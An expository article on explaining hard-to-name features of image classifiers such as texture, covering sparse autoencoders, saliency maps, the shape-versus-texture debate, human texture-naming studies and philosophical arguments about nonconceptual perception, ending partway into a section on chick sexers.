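# Explaining hard-to-name features of image classifiers, such as texture, in words and images

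## Image classifiers, their features and what counts as an explanation

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns an image to one of a set of classes, such as species of bird or types of aircraft. People who rely on a classifier often want to know why it chose one class over another. The usual answer names a feature, which is a property of the image that some part of the model responds to. Many features, such as stripes, wheels or a red eye, are easy to name. Others are hard to name because people have no word for them, have only words that are too coarse, or disagree about the words. The fine texture of a surface is often one of these. Researchers have tried to explain hard-to-name features with existing words, new words, images and combinations of these.

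Two butterflies of Central and South America, *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, show the difficulty. Both taste bad to predators and warn them off with bright wings. Their lineages split about 12 million years ago, but they have evolved to resemble each other (*Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*, 2025). Wing patterns also vary by region, so an *erato* can look more like the local *melpomene* than like an *erato* from elsewhere. A classifier can still tell them apart. In *Using Deep Learning to Quantify Phenotypic Similarities in Mimic Butterfly Species*, Ramirez, Lawrence and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet50, on a collection of 3,822 photographs covering ten subspecies of each species, paired by resemblance. It identified the right subspecies in 96.3% of images, or 83.8% when rare subspecies count as much as common ones.

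Suppose someone asks why the model labelled a photograph *erato* and gets the answer "it has a scaly wing". This is true but doesn't explain the choice, since *melpomene* has scaly wings too. Experts do better, but their wording can also be too vague. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark of consultations with agricultural experts, a user asks whether a butterfly is a checkerspot. The expert replies that it is a pearl crescent, which has "finer and more lace-like black markings". A reader can use that phrase to tell the two butterflies apart side by side, but with only one photograph has to guess how lace-like a pearl crescent's markings should be.

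### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. These pass through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that image, written a = max(0, w·x + b), where x stands for the incoming numbers, w for the weights and b for the constant. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the correct classes tend to get the highest scores.

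A convolutional network such as ResNet50 applies each set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into patches and computes a list of activations (a vector) for each patch. In both designs, features tend to be more complex in later layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers of the InceptionV1 network, and for floppy ears and wheels in later ones.

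The last step, the head, turns the final activations h into one score per class. In the simplest design, the score for class A is w_A·h + b_A, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The choice between classes A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, which is (w_A − w_B)·h plus a constant. A property that adds the same amount to both scores doesn't affect this choice, even if many neurons respond to it.

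A unit is anything inside the model that gives a single such response: a neuron, a channel, or a direction. Directions are included because nothing in training forces the network to give each feature its own neuron. Olah and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these share some subtle look and concluded that they do not. The probable cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

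A feature spread across several neurons corresponds to a particular weighted sum of their activations. For example, a fine wing fringe might raise one neuron's activation by 3 and a second's by 4, while a dark background raises the first by 4 and lowers the second by 3. Both features change both activations, so neither neuron isolates the fringe. The weighted sum 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second does isolate it, because the sum rises by 5 for the fringe and doesn't change for the background. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. When there are more features than neurons, their directions cannot all be at right angles, as they are in this example, so some interference between features remains.

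A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to look for such directions. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both errors in the reconstructed vector and the use of many entries at once, which makes each entry more likely to represent a single feature.

### Discriminative features

A feature is discriminative when its presence helps to tell one class from another. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show class A or class B, and a feature appears in 90% of A's images and 10% of B's. Seeing the feature multiplies the odds on A by 0.90/0.10 = 9, from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 90%. If the feature instead appears in 90% of both classes, the ratio is 0.90/0.90 = 1, and seeing it leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks. Its absence is also uninformative, because it is missing from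 10% of the images in each class.

Real units give graded activations, so *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) scores them by ranking. It takes every pair made of one image from each species and measures the share of pairs in which the unit is more active on the first species. The selectivity score is twice the distance between that share and 50%, which is chance, so it runs from 0 for a useless unit to 1 for a perfect one. If ties count as half, the 90%-against-10% feature scores 0.8 and the 90%-against-90% feature scores 0.

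They tried this on *Heliconius* butterflies, training sparse autoencoders on the activations that DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, produced for 24,800 images. In each of three look-alike pairs, the top-scoring feature matched a trait that biologists already use: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the hindwing rays, or the placement of the red patch on the forewing. Of the top five features in each pair, three to five matched known traits. A co-author did the matching, so some of the matches may have been generous. But the autoencoders had no labels for these traits, so the result is fairly good evidence that separate directions in a model's activations can represent fine wing differences.

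In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) use a similar filter on insect photographs. They keep a unit for a species only if it makes up a larger share of the active units in photographs of that species than in those of the genus as a whole. They note that the cues that separate close relatives are often subtle differences in texture, shape or colour. Some researchers have argued that networks rely on texture above all.

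### Justifying a label and reporting the mechanism

The word "explanation" can refer to an account of which features separate two classes of images or of which features a particular classifier uses, and a classifier may not use every feature that separates the classes. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the distinction with a water bird, the western grebe. A justification gives visible evidence that fits the label, such as "this is a western grebe because it has red eyes." An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output, such as "this is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation." The paper's system writes justifications for bird images because these may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. The paper requires a justification to be both true of the image and specific to the class.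 "A white bird with grey wings" may be true of the image, but it fits several species.

A justification can describe a bird correctly but be wrong about how the classifier identified it. Anyone with a field guide could cite the red eye without examining the model. This hardly matters to a person learning to recognise grebes, but it matters a great deal to a person deciding whether to trust the classifier on new photographs. Beth Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, in which every husky in the training set stands on snow but some later huskies stand on grass. The rule "many white pixels in the bottom half of the image" fits the training set exactly as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". If the classifier learned the snow rule, an explanation that cites the fluffy coat is an excellent justification, but it hides the fact that the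 classifier will fail on huskies standing on grass.

An explanation is faithful when it names what the classifier used, not just something visible in the image. The most direct check is to change the supposed cause inside the model and see how the output changes. To do this, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, encode each patch's activations with a sparse autoencoder and record what the reconstruction misses. They then lower one entry in the encoding, rebuild the activations, add the missing part back so that nothing else changes, and run the rest of the model. On a photograph of a blue jay, they lowered an entry whose most strongly activating images showed blue feathers, and the predicted class changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

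This is good evidence that the direction mattered to that prediction. It is weaker evidence that "blue feathers" is the right description, because the researchers chose those words by looking at the example images. If the direction also responded to fine barring that tends to accompany blue in jays, the intervention would have had the same result. The blue jay is also a chosen example, and the researchers still had to explore manually to find entries they could manipulate. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) blurred image patches and suppressed sparse features in an aircraft classifier, then measured the effect of each on class scores. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, but Sharma also reports that some features had more than one meaning and that the method located features only coarsely within the image.

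### Saliency maps

The most familiar visual explanation is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image that is brightest where the image most affected a class score. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, weights each channel of a late layer by how strongly a small change in that channel would change the score, then adds the weighted channels into one coarse heat map.

Ramirez and colleagues made such maps for their butterfly classifiers. The maps marked fine details of the wing when images were at full resolution, and larger, less detailed sections when images were reduced to the sharpness of butterfly eyesight. The maps gave information about location, but a bright area at the edge of a hindwing does not show whether the score depended on the length of the fringe, its colour, the texture of the scales or the contrast with the black background the researchers had inserted. Adding the channels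 together makes it even harder to tell which feature mattered. Pahuja and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps typically blend several anatomical cues and often mark features that related species share.

*Show and Tell* (2025) says that a heat map can "show where", but that it takes a named concept to "tell what". In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network labelled an ox a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A heat map alone could have marked the ox's flank without showing that the spots were responsible. But the analysis began with a concept someone had already chosen, and there may be no such concept for the grain of a butterfly's wing.

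People also misread saliency maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, and established separately that the networks relied far more on the picture than on the caption. They then showed 50 people saliency maps and asked which of the two mattered more. The participants answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The study covered one task with one group of online workers, and methods have improved since, but in *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still describe many visual explanation methods as weak at linking highlighted pixels to meaningful concepts.

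### Three tests of an explanation

An explanation of a hard-to-name feature therefore has to face three questions, and it can pass one while failing the others.

An explanation of a feature should let someone who has only the explanation tell which new images have the feature. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) automates this check for sparse-autoencoder features. A language model reads captions of image patches, along with a unit's activations on them, and writes an explanation of the unit. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the unit's activation, from 0 to 10, on patches from other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The standard measures of interpretability correlated neither with this score nor with one another, so a good result on one of them is weak evidence that a description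 fits. The score can miss texture, because the predicting model receives captions instead of pixels and can't use a property that the captions omit.

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the classifier, and testing this requires evidence from that classifier. Beattie and colleagues recovered their wing traits from DINOv3. Those traits show what separates the species, but not whether the ResNet50 of Ramirez and colleagues used them.

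One test of an explanation is whether a person can use it. "Feature 1,662 is active" refers precisely to the hindwing-fringe feature, but nobody can apply it to a butterfly. Whether an explanation is usable also depends on who is looking. *The perceptual and spatial architecture of Müllerian mimicry in Heliconius Butterflies* (Lawrence, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) fitted models to the visual systems of birds and butterflies and found that different wing traits stood out for different observers. Among people, a trained lepidopterist and a first-time museum visitor may need quite different explanations of the same wing. Barnes suspects that written instructions for recognising dog breeds would work much less well than showing someone examples, and suggests adding a diagram of each breed's key characteristics to the text.

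## How much image classifiers rely on texture

How often an explanation needs to describe texture depends on how often classifiers use it, and researchers have disagreed about that since 2018. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture.

### What texture is

*Design Characterization for Black-and-White Textures in Visualization* (Tingying He and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition of texture that Hawkins proposed in 1970. It has three conditions: some local order repeats over a region much larger than itself, the order consists of elementary parts in a non-random arrangement, and the parts are roughly alike and about the same size throughout. Woven cloth and brick walls fit this definition well, but grass, fur and granite fit it badly because their elements are arranged partly at random. The paper notes that later researchers accepted randomness as a property of textures.

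A statistical definition works better for fur. Two patches have the same texture if certain summary measurements, taken over each whole patch, match, wherever the individual elements lie. The vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that the right measurements were counts of how often each combination of pixel values occurs. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) instead measured how strongly pairs of channels in a trained network, VGG-19, respond at the same places. For channels i and j, they computed the Gram matrix entry G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk, where F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

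Suppose one channel responds to thin bars, another responds to orange, and a patch has only four positions:

| Patch | Bars | Orange | Gram matrix (rows separated by a semicolon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 2; 2, 2 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0; 0, 2 |
| C | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2; 2, 2 |

All three patches contain the same amount of bar and the same amount of orange. In A and C the bars are orange, and their matrices match even though the bars are in different places. In B the bars lie between the orange spots, so the off-diagonal entries drop to zero and B counts as a different texture.

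Gatys and colleagues tested the definition by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the Gram matrices in several layers matched those of a photograph. For natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. The method sometimes failed on very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls, which Hawkins's definition handles best.

People may put two textures in different classes even when their Gram matrices are similar. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) regrouped 5,640 texture photographs, which people had sorted into 47 named classes, by the similarity of their Gram matrices in 12 networks. The best grouping carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human classes, compared with about 5.5 for a perfect match. A better way of comparing the matrices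 might recover more, but this statistical definition of texture currently captures only part of what people mean by texture words.

The definition also covers more than surface patterns. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrices from a late layer and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers commonly use to train and compare classifiers. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of photographs, against 88.6% for the full network. This doesn't prove that texture is enough to classify the photographs, because a channel in a late layer can respond to a whole eye or wheel, so a late Gram matrix describes small objects as well as surfaces.

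### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran the best-known experiment on how much classifiers rely on texture. They collected 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories and 48 texture images, such as a close-up of elephant skin. They then combined these using style transfer, which gives one picture the Gram-matrix statistics of another while keeping its layout. This produced 1,280 images whose shape and texture could come from different categories. One showed a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 assigned 64% of its confidence to "Indian elephant" and nearly all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

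People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its figure rose from 22% to 81%. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

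Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use overall shape. Their BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50, computes class scores separately for each small patch of a 224-pixel image and averages them, ignoring how the patches fit together. The correct class was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time with 33-pixel-square patches and 80.5% of the time with 17-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

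A classifier can thus do well on ImageNet without using an object's outline, and some ordinary networks seem to do so. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that matched the originals' Gram matrices, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognize. Deeper networks combined parts of the image that were farther apart.

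However, the most influential patches often showed things that are easy to name, not texture in the everyday sense. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by their lettering, and the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it up. Showing that a classifier relies on small patches is therefore weaker evidence that it depends on the fine surface detail that people struggle to describe.

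### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the experiment. Style transfer carried over colour and parts of outlines along with texture. It also covered the background with texture, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second criticism. Removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on stylised images had.

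Many of the images were also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. The original scoring hid a similar problem in the networks because it considered only the 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks answer with any ImageNet class, the networks named the shape in 4% of images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most.

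Kim and colleagues then built a cleaner test from 6,000 images, with ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. This result shows how well the network recognises each cue in a clean example, but not which cue it uses on an ordinary photograph, where both are present.

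### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but leaves strong edges largely intact, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on the 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained for people and some of the networks.

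| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. But by their own measurements, the filter they used to suppress texture left about half of it in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle they used to disrupt shape left less than a fifth. Because the shuffle was the stronger intervention, it could easily hurt a network's performance more even if the network didn't rely more on shape.

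Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. From fixed, hand-designed image measurements, they computed a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an intervention is 1 − J_after/J_before, so if J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

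The matching may not be the only reason for this result. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, and in their pilot test, before any matching, the average convolutional network already kept less accuracy under blur (68%) than under warping (72%). Blur also softens edges, so some of its effect probably comes from a loss of shape. The ranking of the two cues seems to depend a lot on how researchers remove them. There is better evidence that smoothing away texture hurts convolutional networks much more than it hurts people, and this finding matters more for explanation.

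### Transformers and vision-language models

Newer designs appear to depend less on texture. In the table above, the vision transformer loses 8% of its accuracy when texture is smoothed, and CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and text together, loses 5%. Jiang and colleagues found the same trend using blur, with five transformers keeping 84% of their accuracy on average. On the cleaner images of Kim and colleagues, both OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, relied more on shape than on texture. Training on language may reduce reliance on texture, but it is evidently not the only way to do so.

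*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models that answer in text on the original cue-conflict images. Of their multiple-choice answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 53% to 74% matched the shape, compared with about 60% for the CLIP encoder that many of them contain. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the share matching shape between 49% and 72%. An explanation of such a model's answer to one question may therefore be wrong for another question about the same image.

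The evidence on these models is mixed. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models rely on texture over shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders relied mostly on texture and that adding language to their training shifted them towards shape. Gavrikov and colleagues also tested models that are now several generations old, using images with all the faults described above.

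### Where an explanation has to mention texture

None of these experiments directly measures what share of a network's decisions depend on texture. The accuracy lost when texture is smoothed gives a rough estimate, since a network that is right before the smoothing and wrong after it probably needed the texture. On the 16 everyday categories, the basic ResNet-50 lost about one in five of its correct answers, and CLIP lost about one in twenty. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of them breeds or species, Burgert and colleagues found an average loss of 38% for a ResNet-50. The true share could be higher, because the filter leaves much of the texture in place and a network may use texture even when it could classify the image without it. It could also be lower, because the filter damages some shape.

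The classes most dependent on texture included the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the sidewinder rattlesnake, the American alligator and the bolete mushroom. Living things feature heavily, probably because related breeds and species often share an outline. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) found that making networks rely more on shape reduced accuracy more on fine-grained classes than on coarse ones. In *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), a classifier that used only texture attributes identified 28.5% of birds correctly among 200 species, where guessing would give 0.5%. This was more accurate than using the bird dataset's own attributes for shape or for pattern, but not more accurate than using those for the colours of particular body parts.

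*Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) found that texture was the most discriminative cue for only some bird classes, while shape or colour was for others. *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that a bird classifier relied mainly on body plan, because it placed penguins close to auks and petrels despite their very different feathers. This is reasonable evidence about how the network arranges whole orders of birds, but it could still use plumage to tell two petrels apart.

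Texture should matter most for materials, since a towel or a heap of gravel has no fixed outline. Stone walls and guacamole were among the ImageNet classes least affected by shuffling. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which compares how people and vision-language models judge materials, found that changes in lighting and object geometry affected people's judgements differently from the models'. A person and a model may therefore agree about a surface in one photograph but disagree about it in another.

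Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing out texture substantially reduced performance on all five aerial and satellite datasets they tried. Classes such as farmland and housing are repeating patterns from above. In medical images, colour generally mattered more. Texture had a moderate effect for tissue slides and blood cells and little effect for retinal photographs and skin lesions. But the tissue and blood classifiers were almost always right, while the retina and skin classifiers averaged only 44% and 54% accuracy across their classes. A better skin classifier might well use texture that this one had not learned.

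## What makes a visual feature hard to name

People can fail to name a texture, or any other visual feature, for five quite different reasons:

| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| No word exists | The column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water |
| A word exists but is too coarse | "Floppy ear", for ears that differ in length and droop |
| Words exist but people disagree on them | A fabric that one person calls "nubbly" and another "woven" |
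| An expert uses the feature but cannot report it | The sign by which a professional tells male chicks from female |
| People cannot perceive the feature | A faint pixel pattern that changes a classifier's answer |

The remedy depends on why a feature is hard to name. A longer phrase can help when a single word is too coarse, and a shared definition can help when people disagree about a word, but neither helps when people can't see the pattern.

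### Agreeing on textures but not on their names

Brown and Lindsey (2024), in *Categorization and naming of surface texture and color*, gave 16 people 99 physical samples of materials. The samples came in ten colours, counting multicoloured as one, and twelve surface textures, including felt, burlap and glitter. Each person sorted the samples into groups by appearance, in any way they liked, and then gave one term for what the samples in each group shared. One person sorted by both colour and texture. The others chose one or the other:

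| | Sorted by colour | Sorted by texture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 | 11 |
| Groups per person | 9–10 | 11–16 |
| Agreement on the groups | 90% | 95% |
| Different terms used in all | 14 | 100 |
| Samples for which two people chose the same term | 87.4% | 11.7% |

The people who sorted by texture evidently saw much the same distinctions, but they named them slowly and with difficulty, using words such as "shiny" and "woven" for several different textures. The colour figures come from only four people, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because felt, burlap and glitter are easy to tell apart, and people might agree much less about how to sort 99 pieces of burlap.

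People can understand each other's words for a feature even when its naming score is low. Someone who would have said "lumpy" can still follow someone who says "bumpy". Brown, McDonald and Lindsey (2025), in *Communicating about color and texture*, tested this with a two-player game. The first player divided about 100 new samples into two, three or five groups by colour or by texture, and named each group. The second player saw the names and tried to recreate the groups. Across 46 pairs, texture words worked about as well as colour words.

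The researchers scored the game by mutual information, which measures how much one player's grouping reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(i, j) · log₂ [ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ]

Here p(i) is the share of samples that the first player put in group i, p(j) is the share that the second player put in group j, and p(i, j) is the share in both. Suppose Ana divides eight samples into four that are "woven" and four that are "bumpy", and her partner recreates the groups exactly. They score 1 bit, the maximum for two equal groups. Carl makes the same groups but calls them "clothlike" and "pebbled", and his partner also recreates them exactly. Both pairs score 1 bit, although Ana and Carl don't give any sample the same name. If a partner had put one sample from each group in the wrong group, that pair would have scored only 0.19 bits.

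The two results are compatible because the naming study measured whether people independently produce the same word, while the game measured whether one person can work out what another person's word refers to. The second player could also use elimination, so anyone unsure about "pebbled" could first rule out whatever looked clothlike.

The game was also easier because it had only five equal groups. Picking out one of them conveys at most 2.3 bits, whereas picking out one of the 11 to 16 texture groups that people made on their own would convey about 3.5 to 4 bits if those groups were equal in size. The game is therefore good evidence that people can convey broad differences in texture without agreeing on words beforehand, but not that they can convey fine ones.

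Brown and McDonald's team also had 11 adults name samples freely. On average, each of 17 texture terms covered 6.5 samples, while each of 12 colour terms covered 19. Texture words had no advantage over colour words in the game, even though these counts suggest that they narrow the choice further, perhaps because a narrow word helps only if the listener applies it to the same samples as the speaker. Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) point out in *Shades of confusion* that partners bring quite different expectations to a conversation.

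Someone reading an explanation of a classifier is more like the second player than like a participant in the naming study, because the reader only has to understand the word. But the reader often gets one label for one image, without the contrasting names and samples that helped the second player.

### The dimensions behind the words

People who choose different words for a texture may still have the same properties in mind. Ravishankar Rao and Lohse (1996), in *Towards a texture naming system*, asked 20 people to group 56 photographs from Brodatz's album, a standard collection of textures, and to rate each one on 12 scales. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges pictures in a space so that those people often group together lie close together. Three dimensions fitted the groupings well:

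- repetitive or non-repetitive;
- high-contrast and non-directional, or low-contrast and directional;
- granular, coarse and simple, or non-granular, fine and complex.

Bhushan and colleagues (1997), in *The Texture Lexicon*, did much the same with English texture words in place of pictures. The words fell into eleven clusters, which also fitted into three dimensions: repetitive or not, running in lines or in circles, and simple or complex. The researchers then measured how strongly words and pictures were associated, using a coefficient that runs from 0 for no association to a little under 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.63 when people matched words to given pictures and 0.56 when they matched pictures to given words. This fairly strong link is consistent with the low agreement in the naming study because it is between categories of words and categories of pictures, so it can be strong even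 if people pick different words from the same category.

Studies agree less on what the dimensions are. *Development of the NBT-53 Texture Library for the Study of Texture Semantics* (Chinni, Colón and colleagues, 2025) reports over 11,000 similarity judgements from 59 people on Brodatz textures adjusted to the same lightness. Three dimensions again described the results, but these were fine or coarse, hard or soft, and random or non-random. Only regularity appears in all three studies, though coarseness appears in both that used pictures.

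People thus seem to share a rough set of dimensions for texture, which vary somewhat with the pictures and the task. These dimensions are too rough to describe many of the features that classifiers use. "Fine, soft and irregular" could describe moss, felt or a moth's wing. A classifier that separates two species of moth by their wing scales uses differences that this description doesn't capture.

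### What a word loses

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) argues that describing a unit with a word always loses something, and that images represent units better. It describes a way to explore the GoogLeNet classifier using an image for each neuron, and supports the argument with three cases.

GoogLeNet has several neurons that detect floppy ears, and they appear to respond most strongly to slightly different amounts of droop, ear lengths and surroundings. Calling all of them "floppy ear" hides those differences. How much this matters depends on the classes. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the score for basset hound and 1 to the score for beagle, while another adds 1 for basset hound and 2 for beagle. The label "floppy ear" fits both neurons but cannot explain why they affect the two scores differently.

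A phrase can recover some of what the single word loses. The article tells the neurons apart using ordinary words for droop, length and surroundings, but these words don't specify amounts. A reader can't tell from "long, drooping ears" how long the ears must be before the neuron responds, and a measurement in pixels would be hard to apply by eye.

The second case is the column of shimmering light on rippling water, which is familiar to the eye but has no good description in words, according to the article. Yet most readers will know what the phrase means, because they can remember how the pattern looks once they know the circumstances in which it appears. So a feature without a name can still be described if the reader has seen it and it appears in circumstances that are easy to state. The grain of a butterfly's wing may meet neither condition. Calling it "the grain on the hindwing of *Heliconius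 erato*" would help only people who already knew the butterfly.

Finally, a network may learn abstractions so alien that language "would fail us entirely". The article gives no example, so this is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. Images also look least promising as a replacement for words in this case, because if a pattern looks like noise to people, a picture of it will too.

The argument is convincing when applied to single words, but weaker when applied to phrases and comparisons. Images also have a drawback, because a picture of one ear shows its colour, lighting and fur as well as its droop, but not which of these the neuron responds to.

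### Is "that shade" a concept?

Philosophers have a more general version of this argument. In 1982 Gareth Evans questioned whether people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (Mandik, 2011) cites estimates of about ten million distinguishable colours and eleven basic colour words in English, or roughly 900,000 colours per word. Someone may see that two reds differ while having only the concept "red" for both. Evans concluded that perception has nonconceptual content, meaning that it represents the world in more detail than the perceiver's concepts can capture.

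John McDowell replied in 1994 that people have more concepts than general words. Someone looking at a paint chip can think "that shade", and this demonstrative concept is exactly as fine-grained as the perception, because the chip determines which shade the concept refers to.

The main objection is that a concept has to outlast the sample. Someone who has the concept "dog" can apply it to a second dog tomorrow. Diana Raffman pointed out in 1995 that people can tell some shades apart side by side but not when they see one after the other. In Mandik's example, a shopper picks a paint chip, says "let's paint our apartment this color", and drops it into a pile of similar chips. The shopper may then have no idea which one it was. Mandik sets out Raffman's argument for two such shades of blue, seen a moment apart:

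1. The two blues look different to the person, even though they appear at different times.
2. To have a concept of the first blue, the person must be able to remember it when the second appears.
3. If experience is entirely conceptual, a person who experiences the first blue must have a concept of it.
4. The person cannot tell the second blue from the first, so the person has not remembered the first.

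If all of this is right, the person experienced the first blue without having a concept of it, and experience is not entirely conceptual.

Philippe Chuard rejects the second step. He imagines a woman who loses all memory of her own life but keeps her general knowledge. She can still see that a shape is a triangle, so she has the concept, although she cannot recognise it as the same shape she saw before. Mandik instead questions the first step. Each chip may look simply light blue on its own, and the difference may appear only when the chips are seen together. The ordinary concept "darker than" then captures the difference. Mandik admits that the simplest form of this reply has weaknesses. People can also combine concepts, which supports the reply more generally. "More red than orange" is finer than either colour word, so counting words understates what people can describe.

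The question remains open. *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience* (Settegast, 2023) defends McDowell's reply but acknowledges that philosophers widely consider it inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) points out that even a successful defence would show only that people have concepts this fine, not that they need them to see.

Kelly's *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* (1998) raises a different problem, which bears more directly on texture. A white wall looks different in sun and in shade, although its colour is the same, so the phrase "that colour" cannot capture the difference. The look of a colour also depends on the object. Kelly cites Maurice Merleau-Ponty's claim that the blue of a carpet would not be the same blue if it were not "a woolly blue". If this is right, a cropped photograph would preserve more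 of how the carpet looks than a plain swatch of its colour.

People who explain classifiers don't have to settle the nature of experience. Even if McDowell is right, an explanation that relies on the words "that texture" needs an image, because the phrase means nothing unless the texture is in view. Raffman's evidence also suggests that someone checking a new photograph should have the example beside it. If people remember textures less finely than they see them, as they seem to with shades, a person who puts the example away may forget the detail that words couldn't supply.

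### A skill that experts could not explain

People can use a visual feature without being able to put it into words. Professional chick sexers, for example, separate day-old males from females for egg producers. The best sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. Chick sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002).

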